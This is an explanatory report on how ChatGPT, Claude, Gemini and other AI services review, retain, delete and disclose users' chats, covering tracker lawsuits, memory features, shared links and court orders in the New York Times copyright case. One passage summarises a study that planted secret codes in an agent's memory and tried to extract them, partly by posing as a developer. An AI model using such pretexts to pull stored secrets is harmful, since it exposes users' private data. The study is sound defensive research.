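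Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that human reviewers read some chats from users who have the training setting on. It removes the link to the user's ID before anyone reads a chat, limits access to a small number of staff who work on training, and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google also disconnects chats from accounts before contractors see them.

Turning off training use reduces the number of people who may read a chat. With ChatGPT, opting out should keep a chat away from reviewers who work on improving the model, unless the user rates an answer. With Gemini, turning Keep activity off does the same for future chats. Neither setting stops people from reading chats for other reasons, such as investigating abuse.

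Christakis recommends that every service show a clear notice about human review, as Gemini does, and, where feasible, tell users when a reviewer opens their conversation. The qualifier matters because telling someone under investigation for fraud would tip them off. He also proposes a more ambitious "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no ads, short retention and as little human access as possible. Encryption would enforce some of these limits, so users would not have to rely only on the company's word. He thinks companies could offer it at scale but leaves the technical design open.

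### The lawsuits over Meta and Google trackers

Several lawsuits from 2026 concern data sent from the user's own browser, which turning off training would not stop. *OpenAI Accused Of Giving ChatGPT User Info To Meta, Google* (Konnath, 2026) describes a proposed class action that a ChatGPT user filed on 5 May. Top Class Actions (2026) described a suit by Saje Lim with the same central claim, that OpenAI passed users' queries to Meta and Google without their knowledge or consent. The most detailed account is of *Couture v. OpenAI Global*, which Amargo Couture of San Diego filed in a federal court in California on 13 May.

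Couture's complaint alleges that OpenAI embedded the Meta Pixel in ChatGPT's website, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising. The Pixel is code that reports visits to Meta so that businesses can aim ads at their visitors. According to the complaint, ChatGPT generates a short title when a user starts a chat, and this also becomes the title of the browser tab. The Pixel allegedly sends that title to Meta together with cookies, which are small files in the browser. One cookie contains the user's Facebook ID, which anybody can use to look up the user's profile. The complaint reproduces a transmission recorded on 28 April 2026, in which the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" went to Meta.

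Google Analytics allegedly received the same title and, at login, a hashed version of the user's email address. Hashing turns an address into a random-looking string. But the same address always produces the same string, so a company that already knows the address can match the two.

The recorded transmission is fairly strong evidence that titles left the browser, though it comes from one side of a lawsuit. It also fits the finding of Oliveira and colleagues that several chatbot services passed chat titles to outside companies. It is less certain how much the titles reveal. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that a model probably writes them and that its instructions might keep sensitive details out. The complaint gives no example of a title more embarrassing than a football result.

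The law is uncertain too. The federal wiretapping statute normally exempts a party to the conversation, and OpenAI is a party to every chat. Couture argues that the exemption does not apply because OpenAI intercepted the messages to commit a further wrong. She also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's wiretapping statute by helping Meta and Google listen in. In August 2025, a jury found that Meta had broken the California statute by collecting health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. Meta and Google are not defendants in Couture's case, but they are defendants in a similar suit that a user filed against the AI search company Perplexity in March 2026.

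OpenAI had not publicly responded to Couture's complaint when PPC Land reported on it in May. The company says on its help pages that it does not share chat content for marketing or advertising. If the complaint is accurate, this is true only if a chat's title does not count as content. PPC Land also reported that OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 disclosed for the first time that the company shares user information with marketing partners. That information does not necessarily include anything from the chats.

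The cookies could connect a title to Couture's profiles because she used one browser for Facebook, Google and ChatGPT and stayed logged in to all three. Using ChatGPT in a browser with no Facebook or Google login would remove the most direct of those connections. The hashed email address would still be a link for anyone who signs in to ChatGPT with the address they use for Facebook or Google.

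## What deleting a chat removes and what it leaves

Opting out of training does not delete anything, so a user who wants a chat removed still has to delete it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have separate controls for chats, files, memories, shared links and the whole account. Deleting something with one control usually leaves whatever the others cover, and some copies cannot be deleted with any of them.

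### Chats and files

OpenAI can take up to 30 days to clear a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems, but even its support staff cannot restore the chat during that time. Anthropic has the same deadline for deleted Claude conversations. According to its *Delete or rename a conversation*, projects and account information stay until the user deletes those too.

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also removes any material that ChatGPT fetched into it from a connected app. If ChatGPT had read chapter nine in the novelist's Google Drive, deleting the chat would remove the text from the chat but leave the original in Drive.

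She can also delete all her chats at once. ChatGPT has an option for this under Data controls, which includes chats inside projects, and on Claude she can select every conversation and delete them together. Some files remain after she clears her history. If she added chapter nine to a ChatGPT project, the file stays until she deletes it or the project. A file that she uploaded to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular task, stays until she deletes the GPT. The tick box for deleting saved files along with a chat does not always appear, and OpenAI warns that without it the files remain.

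Gemini keeps chats in Gemini Apps Activity, where users can delete them manually or turn off automatic deletion. Deleting this activity does not remove what Gemini has already passed to other Google services or outside apps, files the user added to a notebook, or anything that Gemini Spark, a feature that carries out tasks, saved on its remote computer.

Canvas apps, which are small web programs that Gemini users build and publish, give people the least control. Only the creator of an app can delete text that other people type into it.

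### Temporary chats

Temporary chats are deleted automatically, but not always immediately. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to *Use incognito chats*. On both services, a temporary chat can last about as long as an ordinary chat that the user deletes the same day. The benefit is that the company does not train on it, the assistant saves nothing from it to memory, and the user does not have to remember to delete it.

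Google keeps temporary chats for a much shorter time, 72 hours, the same as chats with Keep activity off. A temporary chat that a human reviewer reads for safety reasons might be kept longer, because Google's three-year rule for reviewed chats could apply to it.

ChatGPT can use existing memories in a temporary chat unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message. Claude does not use its memory in an incognito chat but still has access to the user's stated preferences. Users can save a temporary chat in ChatGPT, and any files they uploaded may then go into the file store too. They cannot convert an incognito chat in Claude to a regular one. Some custom GPTs send data to outside companies, which may keep it for longer than 30 days even if the chat was temporary.

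### Chats that companies keep for years

The usual deletion deadlines may not apply if a reviewer reads a chat, safety software flags it or the user rates a reply. The table gives the longest retention period each company states on its help pages.

| Copy | Longest stated period |
|---|---|
| Temporary chat in Gemini, or any chat with Keep activity off | 72 hours |
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT, incognito chat in Claude | 30 days |
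| Ordinary chat in ChatGPT or Claude, after the user deletes it | 30 days |
| Claude chat that safety software has flagged | 2 years |
| Gemini chat that a human reviewer has read | 3 years |
| Claude chat in which the user rated a reply | 5 years |
| De-identified training copy of a Claude chat | 5 years |
| Safety score on a flagged Claude chat | 7 years |
| ChatGPT chat that OpenAI had de-identified before the user deleted it | None stated |

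Google keeps a reviewed chat along with related data such as the user's language, device type, location information and feedback. Neither the user nor Google's automatic deletion can remove any of this early.

The retention of flagged chats matters most to people who write about violence or crime. Anthropic does not explain why it may keep a flagged chat's safety score for five years longer than its text. The score takes up almost no space and reveals much less than the text, and the company may want it to identify people who repeatedly break its rules.

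Exempting flagged chats from deletion makes sense, because otherwise someone could erase the evidence of a scam by deleting the chat. But the two-year rule applies to whatever the software flags, and Anthropic mentions no shorter period for chats flagged by mistake. A fictional murder scene flagged as a plan would be kept as long as a real plan, unless somebody at the company corrected the error.

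A court can also order a company to keep chats that it would otherwise delete.

### The exemption for de-identified chats

OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days does not cover chats that it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account. Disassociating a chat means removing the database link between the chat and the account. When a user deletes a chat, the software looks for copies labeled with that chat or that user, so it has no direct way to find a copy that carries neither label. Google gives the same reason for keeping reviewed chats.

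Cutting the link between de-identified copies and the users they came from protects those users. If a company kept a list matching copies to users so that it could delete copies on request, anyone who obtained the list could undo the de-identification.

The weakness of this argument is that a long personal text can identify its author without any label. Someone who had followed the trial of the novelist's brother might recognise the family from chapter nine, even without her name on it. The novelist would then be unable to delete a text that still identifies her. Short factual questions, which probably make up a large share of chats, carry much less of this risk.

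The exemption covers only chats that OpenAI de-identified before the user deleted them. King and colleagues could not determine from any company's documents when de-identification happens. A user therefore cannot know whether deleting a chat from last week will still remove it, but deletion is more likely to work on one from ten minutes ago.

Anthropic de-identifies its training copies too, but it must be able to match a deleted chat with its copy to keep its promise to leave deleted chats out of future training. Its copies are therefore probably less anonymous than OpenAI's and easier to withdraw. Anthropic also says it may de-identify personal data for research or statistics and then keep it longer, but it gives no limit.

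### Memories

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants ChatGPT to forget a fact has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the fact first came up, and check archived chats, saved files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

Several of ChatGPT's memory controls remove less than they seem to. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the source. Turning memory off leaves old chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. The memory summary that users can read is incomplete, so a fact missing from it may still be stored.

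According to Anthropic, Claude used to summarise a user's chats once a day, and a deleted chat dropped out of the summary within 24 hours. In 2026, Claude began saving individual topics during the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries Claude made from it.

The new system lets users read and delete each topic, and it lets Claude use a new fact in the next chat without waiting for a daily update. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never saves criminal history or financial account numbers. But users can delete single entries only while memory is on. If they pause memory, Claude keeps everything it has already saved. "Reset memory" permanently deletes all of it.

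Deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using what was in it, but instructions the user has asked Gemini to save stay until the user removes them.

OpenAI also makes "safety summaries", which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They help ChatGPT notice danger that builds up over several chats, even when each request might look harmless by itself. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the changes improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

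OpenAI says it keeps the summaries "only for a limited time", without specifying how long. Turning memory off does not disable the safety features that use them. Fiction about suicide could be a difficult case. OpenAI's evaluators gave the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes.

### Why a summary outlasts the chat

A memory is new text that a model writes and the software stores separately from the chat. Deleting the chat leaves the memory in place unless the developers have recorded which chat it came from. Even then, it can be unclear whether to delete the memory too. If the novelist mentioned her brother's trial in six chats and deletes one, the other five still support the memory. Users who are only tidying their history may also want the assistant to keep remembering them.

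In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much information can survive this way. They built a memory system that stored either the user's messages, the key facts from them or a one-sentence summary of the session after each session ended. When someone asked a question, the system looked up the most similar entries and gave them to the model with the question.

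The researchers took chat histories from LongMemEval, a public test set, and planted three made-up codes in each, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", which they presented as the user's private session token. A model could not have learned the codes in training, and with about 5.6 billion possible codes, it could not realistically guess one. They then tried to get the codes back by asking for them directly, asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who wanted a copy of the memory. They counted a code as recovered only if the model repeated it exactly.

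Summarising alone made the codes harder to extract. With Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the researchers recovered 73% of the codes when the system stored full messages and 29% when it stored key facts. The assistant's score on questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. Results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

They then tested deletion in 50 cases. Their measure, the forgetting residue score (FRS), is the share of codes that someone can still extract after the deletion. They calculated it separately for the original messages and for the summaries and reported the worse of the two:

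FRS(worst) = max(FRS(messages), FRS(summaries))

A score of zero means that no planted code was recovered. When the system deleted only the original messages and kept the key-fact summaries, the score was 0.21 for Gemma and 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini, so about a fifth of the planted codes were still recoverable.

With Gemma, the score was also 0.21 when the researchers deleted nothing, so deletion does not explain the codes missing in the other four-fifths of cases. The summaries had left most of the codes out from the start, and deleting the original messages removed none of the codes that the summaries did contain.

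Three other methods reduced the score to zero: regenerating the summary from the cleaned messages, removing the secret from every store, and replacing it everywhere with a redaction marker. Developers can therefore solve the problem with fairly ordinary engineering, as long as they deal with the summaries as well as the messages.

This was a small test of a system that the researchers built, so it does not show how often ChatGPT or Claude leaves something behind. Random codes are also unlike most secrets. In the paper's other measurements, summarising tended to drop exact strings of characters, while facts that a model could reword survived almost unchanged. "The user's brother was on trial" is a fact of that kind, so the share that survives in practice could be well above a fifth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their exact-match method cannot detect reworded facts.

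### Shared links and public feeds

Sharing a chat creates another copy, usually a snapshot on a web page that anyone with the link can open. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, deleting a conversation also removes its link. But if a friend had opened the link and continued the conversation, the friend's account would hold a private copy that the novelist could not delete. Her snapshot could include uploaded files. OpenAI offers no way to set an expiry date or to limit a link from a personal account to particular people.

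On Carat, a smaller AI service, a shared link keeps working after the user deletes the original chat, so the user has to delete the link as well. Claude users can turn a link off from the Share menu or the privacy settings, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. Claude's snapshots leave out attached files, and viewers can copy or screenshot the chat but cannot continue it.

People often share a link with one friend in mind, but search engines have repeatedly made such pages easy to find. In April 2025, OpenAI's help page said that search engines did not list ChatGPT's shared links in their results. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* reports that this text later disappeared from the page, and that in July OpenAI removed an option for making shared chats discoverable, calling it a "short-lived experiment". Dataconomy, citing Fast Company, reports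 that a Google search at the time found nearly 4,500 conversations, and Google may not have listed every shared chat.

Shared chats from xAI's chatbot Grok also appeared in search results in 2025. That year, some people posted personal questions on Discover, a public feed in the Meta AI app, apparently without realising that strangers would see them.

Shared Claude conversations also appeared in Google search results in July 2026. Nolan's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Reddit users found a Google query that listed them, and that some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Malwarebytes' *Shared Claude chats were searchable on Google* (2026) also mentions work notes and erotic chats. The indexing appeared to stop within days, but the links still worked for anyone who already had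 them.

Anthropic told reporters that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), it said that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link somewhere search engines can see it, such as a forum. That is plausible because each link contains a long random string, but it may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic now says that every shared page carries a "noindex" instruction, a request that search engines not list the page, and that the major ones obey it. If so, the pages in Google's results probably had no working instruction at the time.

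A user who finds their shared chat in search results should first turn off the link, which stops people from opening the page. The entry may stay in the results for some time, though Google has a tool for removing outdated content. Archive sites may have saved their own copies, and the user has to ask each site to delete its copy.

### Deleting the account

Deleting an account removes more than clearing the history does. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, the company deletes the account's data within 30 days, except for a limited set that it may keep for longer "where required or permitted by law". "Permitted" covers much more than "required", since the law lets a company keep many things that it does not have to keep. The user cannot reactivate the account but can open a new one with the same email address after 30 days.

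Deleting a ChatGPT account removes the user's shared conversation links. It may not remove links to scheduled tasks, which are prompts that ChatGPT runs at set times, so OpenAI advises users to delete them first. Deleting a Claude account permanently removes the user's conversations and projects, so Anthropic's *Delete your Claude account* recommends exporting anything worth keeping beforehand.

Perplexity, an AI search company, gives users 30 days to cancel an account deletion. Logging in during that time cancels it, even if the user only wanted to check that the account was gone.

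### One chat, deleted on day 10

Suppose the novelist uploads chapter nine on day 1, with training turned on, and the assistant saves a memory that she is writing a courtroom novel. On day 3, she gives one reply a thumbs-up. On day 5, she sends a friend a public link to the chat, and the friend saves a copy. On day 10, she turns the link off and deletes the chat, but she forgets to delete the memory and, on ChatGPT, the saved chapter file.

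The table shows what could still exist under the companies' stated rules if OpenAI de-identified a copy before day 10 and a Google reviewer read the Gemini chat.

| Copy | Day 11 | Day 41 | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: the chat | On OpenAI's systems | Gone | Gone |
| ChatGPT: de-identified copy | Kept | Kept | May still exist, with no end date |
| ChatGPT: saved memory and file | In her account | In her account | In her account until she deletes them |
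| Claude: the chat | On Anthropic's systems | Gone | Gone |
| Claude: the rated conversation | Kept | Kept | Kept for up to two more years |
| Claude: memory entry | In her account | In her account | In her account until she deletes it |
| Gemini: the chat | On Google's systems | Possibly in backups | Gone |
| Gemini: reviewed copy | Kept | Kept | At or near the end of its period |
| The friend's copy | With the friend | With the friend | With the friend until they delete it |

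On day 11, she can no longer see the deleted chat, but perhaps very little has changed on the company's servers. By day 41, the complete chat under her name should be gone from ChatGPT and Claude, which is the most important result for her privacy. The chapter may still be in ChatGPT's file store under her name, because she did not delete it there.

She could have avoided several of these leftovers. On day 10, she could have deleted the memory and the file along with the chat. Without her thumbs-up on day 3, Anthropic would not have had a rated conversation to keep for five years. But no setting would have let her delete the friend's copy or the one that Google's reviewer had read. If a training run had already used the chapter by day 10, deleting the chat would not have changed the finished model either.

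If Claude's software had flagged the chapter's courtroom evidence for safety on day 1, Anthropic could hold the text longer, until about the end of the second year. After three years the text should be gone, but the safety score could remain for another four.

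## Court orders that keep deleted chats

If the novelist had deleted a ChatGPT conversation in June 2025, a court order would have required OpenAI to keep the text past its usual 30-day deadline. The order came from a copyright lawsuit to which neither she nor any other ordinary user was a party.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, accusing it of copying millions of articles to train its models. Other news publishers, including the *Daily News*, Ziff Davis, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, brought similar suits, and a federal court in New York now hears the cases together. The publishers also claim that ChatGPT repeats passages of their work word for word. Evidence of that would be in users' chats. In an American lawsuit, both sides must preserve relevant evidence and hand it over before trial, in a stage called discovery.

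### The preservation order of 13 May 2025

The fullest public account of what happened is in a motion by the publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026). In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep chats containing their content. OpenAI replied that it lacked the technology to identify those chats. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, ordered the company to keep and set apart "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Output logs are OpenAI's records of chats.

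An order limited to chats about news articles would have affected very few people. But if nobody could sort the chats, keeping the relevant ones meant keeping everything. The publishers now say OpenAI could have sorted them all along.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, which the judge excluded at a hearing on 27 May, or ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. The normal deletion rules would therefore have applied if the novelist had deleted a chat from her publisher's Enterprise account, but not if she had deleted it from her own Plus account.

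OpenAI called the demand an overreach based on speculation and said it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to its users. Judge Wang refused to narrow the order, as the law firm Duane Morris notes in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. In June, the district judge in charge of the case, Sidney Stein, said OpenAI had to keep preserving the logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

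OpenAI's obligation under the order ended on 26 September 2025. The company has gone back to its usual deletion rules for new chats, but in October 2025 it said it would still store "limited historical April–September 2025 user data" because the *Times* continued to demand it. The data probably starts in April because chats deleted in the middle of that month had not yet reached the 30-day deadline when the order arrived.

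OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open this data, and only to meet legal obligations. It gave no date for deleting the data. It also said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. A chat that the novelist deleted in Edinburgh in June 2025 should therefore be gone by now, but if she had been living in New York, OpenAI might still have it.

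### Twenty million chats for the publishers

The publishers also wanted to read chats, which led to a separate dispute over different data. They first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI, and later for a sample of 120 million. They then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' articles, the legal news site National Law Review reports. The publishers refused, and on 7 November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing personal details.

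OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to its *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. This order therefore did not cover chats that users had deleted before OpenAI drew the sample, whereas the May order applied specifically to deleted chats.

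OpenAI said that "99.99%" of the chats had nothing to do with the case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. The publishers answered that they needed the sample to test OpenAI's defences as well as to look for copied articles. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its harm to the market for the original. How people use ChatGPT is evidence on both points. Judge Wang accepted that even chats with no trace of a news article could be relevant to the defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

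That is a reasonable answer to the relevance objection, but if every chat is evidence of how people use ChatGPT, a court could justify handing over any number of them. The limit has to come from the rule that discovery must be proportionate to the needs of the case. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI argued that the order broke that rule.

On privacy, Brodkin (2025) reports in *OpenAI slams court order* that OpenAI stressed each log was a whole conversation with many prompts and replies. A whole conversation usually reveals much more about a person than a single question. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an article sceptical of anonymisation, quotes OpenAI's complaint that these users had "no opportunity to defend their information from disclosure". OpenAI also pointed out that the publishers had refused to produce their own employees' chat logs because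 the employees might have typed something sensitive. The publishers' letter (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

Judge Wang called OpenAI users' concerns sincere but thought three safeguards addressed them. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order already restricted what the lawyers could do with evidence. Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

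Judge Stein found OpenAI's comparison to an earlier case about secret wiretaps weak because ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. His reasoning about voluntary disclosure would apply to nearly everything people type into a chatbot. He also found no authority that required a court to choose the least burdensome method of discovery, so Judge Wang did not have to choose OpenAI's filtered search.

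Anthropic agreed to hand over five million users' chats in a separate copyright case, and the publishers cited this as an example for OpenAI to follow. In January 2026, the publishers were also asking the court to order Microsoft to produce Copilot logs, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

### Whether de-identification protected anyone

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per chat. Judge Wang called this "mind boggling" and said the added layers of redaction had made the data "unusable". OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust". On 22 January 2026, it delivered a version with fewer redactions, though the publishers say many remained, including some that covered the names and web addresses of their own newspapers.

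De-identification is difficult because software that removes anything that might identify a person also removes much of what makes a text worth reading. If it removes less, the stories remain, and a reader who knew the people involved might still recognise them, as with the novelist's chapter nine.

In practice, limits on who could read the chats provided most of the protection. Under the terms OpenAI described in November 2025, only the publishers' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired could read them, and the *Times* could not make the data public outside the court process. OpenAI's running page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, adds that access controls aim to stop the *Times* from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant. For most people in the sample, the most likely harm is that a stranger bound by a court order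 intruded on their privacy by reading an anonymous chat without asking them.

The search turned up very little copying. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word repetition in the 20 million chats, a rate of 0.00012%. The experts for the *Times* and the *Daily News* found almost the same rate, 0.00011%, and the other publishers' experts found lower rates. The longest passages anyone found were 29 and 43 words.

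These figures support OpenAI's earlier argument that nearly all the chats were irrelevant. The publishers reply that the sample was skewed because OpenAI's changes to it left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched a live web page to answer a question. They say this is one of the main ways ChatGPT uses their articles.

### The 78 million chats that OpenAI already had

While OpenAI was fighting over the 20 million chats, it had a much larger de-identified collection. Before ChatGPT launched, the company had begun Project Giraffe, its work on regurgitation. By June 2023, the project's staff had gathered 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them. A smaller collection held another 10 million.

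On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million chats to the news publishers and book authors suing it, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The chats date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing training text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they should be a better place to look for copied articles. The publishers learned what the chats were by questioning an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, under oath.

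OpenAI had opposed the handover, partly on privacy grounds. It also argued that the collections contained nothing new, since it had drawn them from the same body of conversations as the 20 million. In May 2026, it told the publishers that the set of 78 million had been on a computer they could inspect since April 2025. The publishers found this baffling. If OpenAI is right, opposing lawyers had access to 78 million chats while the company was publicly campaigning to keep 20 million from them.

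By September 2026, the two sides' experts had together identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). The 108 million matches the sum of the 20 million and the 88 million.

### The sanctions motion of 9 July 2026

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to impose sanctions, or penalties, on OpenAI for the way it had handled evidence. Much of the public version of the motion is blacked out, including parts of Monaco's testimony. What remains contains serious allegations about deletion:

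- Since the *Times* sued, OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable.
- It destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had written with saving turned off, and virtually all of its API logs.
- It went on deleting after the order of 13 May 2025, and more than a million chats chosen for the sample of 20 million disappeared before it delivered them.

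OpenAI replaced the missing chats with others. It replaced a further 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the replacements make up 10% of the sample, although their figures add up to closer to 9%.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court. Monaco swore in May 2025 that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content and would need to build one. The publishers say OpenAI had by then already searched tens of millions of chats in Project Giraffe, and had searched its API logs soon after the *Times* sued for examples quoted in the complaint. Ian Crosby, the newspaper's lead lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had lied to the publishers, the public and the court.

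The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial regurgitation, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. If the judge agreed, OpenAI could no longer use the 24-in-20-million figure, which is among its best evidence.

OpenAI denies the accusations. In its August reply, it said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the publishers of misdescribing events and treating routine practices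 as misconduct.

The allegation about the May order is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI told users in June 2025 that it was storing the content covered by the order separately in a secure system. The publishers say it considered complying, decided this would be difficult and took no steps, but the passages of testimony they cite are blacked out. Judge Wang said in February 2026 that there was still an issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied. Some of the deletions from the sample may have happened after 26 September 2025, when the order had ended, but the publishers argue that OpenAI had a general duty to preserve evidence from the day the *Times* sued.

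The motion was still pending in September 2026, when both sides asked the court to decide the main questions without a trial. The publishers have held back part of their case against OpenAI until the motion is settled. OpenAI's running page lists no ruling on sanctions in entries up to 30 October, although the company chooses what to include. The court had also not decided the main questions by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

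### What the filings reveal about deletion

The publishers complain that OpenAI destroyed evidence by deleting too many chats. Many of these were chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete, or had written in a temporary chat so that it would not keep them. In the summer of 2025, users had reason to complain that OpenAI was deleting too little.

The publishers' case against OpenAI provides some of the best available evidence on whether deleting chats removes them. The publishers had strong reasons to find surviving copies, and the judge was often willing to order OpenAI to produce them, yet the publishers said that billions of chats were gone. OpenAI told the court that it cannot retrieve or restore what it deleted. Neither side was trying to reassure users, so their agreement is more convincing than a help page.

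The filings also give more detail than the privacy policy. OpenAI keeps recent chats searchable in what it calls 30-day tables, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Its lawyers told the court that the 30 days apply even to material already marked for deletion, "so that we can go back". A deleted chat therefore remains readable and searchable for most of that month.

Compression does not remove any data. Monaco swore in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier attempt to retrieve individual records from the main offline store, and that retrieving and cleaning a sample would take considerable time and money. This store appears to be separate from the history that users see, since ChatGPT can open a two-year-old chat almost instantly. So OpenAI probably has at least two copies of a chat that the user has not deleted.

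The collection of 78 million chats shows that in 2026 OpenAI still held de-identified copies from 2023 for its own research. The public filings do not establish whether users had since deleted any of those chats. Even if they had, OpenAI's deletion promise does not cover de-identified copies.

The table compares the three sets of chats.

| | April–September 2025 data | Sample of 20 million | Collection of 78 million |
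|---|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI had it | A court ordered OpenAI to keep it | OpenAI drew it for the lawsuit | OpenAI gathered it to study regurgitation |
| When people wrote the chats | Not fully stated | December 2022 to November 2024 | By June 2023 |
| Chats that users had already deleted | Included | Left out | Not stated |
| Who can read it | A small OpenAI legal and security team | The publishers' outside lawyers and consultants | OpenAI, and lawyers for the publishers and authors |

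### Demands for one person's chats

Courts and investigators can also ask for a particular person's chats. In the United States, investigators can apply for a warrant, which a judge grants only on finding probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Lawyers can often issue a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, without asking a judge first. In a civil lawsuit, the other side can also demand relevant chats from the user, who may have to export them from the account.

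Deleting chats at that stage can make things worse. The duty to preserve evidence, which the publishers invoke against OpenAI, also applies to individuals. It begins when someone knows or should know that the evidence may matter in a lawsuit. If a court finds that a person destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, it may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. If a witness from the brother's trial threatened to sue the novelist for libel over chapter nine, she should keep her chats and talk to a lawyer.

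Conversations with a chatbot may not be covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers under American law. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case, the defendant had used Claude to work through his possible defences, and agents found the resulting documents when they searched his home. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the documents were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. The defendant had also acted on his own initiative, and the judge left open whether the answer might differ for a client whose lawyer had told them to use the tool.

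## Stories, role-play and images on creative platforms

A court can make a company hand over only the data it has, and some fiction-writing tools store very little that anyone except the writer can read. Others store manuscripts much as ChatGPT stores chats, and one of the best-known image generators makes users' images public unless they pay for privacy.

Five services cover most of that range. Sudowrite is a writing tool for novelists. NovelAI writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. Latitude's AI Dungeon is a text adventure that a player and a model write in turns. DreamGen offers role-play with AI characters, and Midjourney makes images and video. The table draws on Sudowrite's and NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, AI Dungeon's *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?*, DreamGen's *Terms of Service & Privacy Policy FAQ* and Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private*.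 The entry on Midjourney's training comes from Terms.Law (2026), which ran an automated review of the company's privacy policy in July.

| Service | What the company stores | Who can read unpublished work | Training on users' work |
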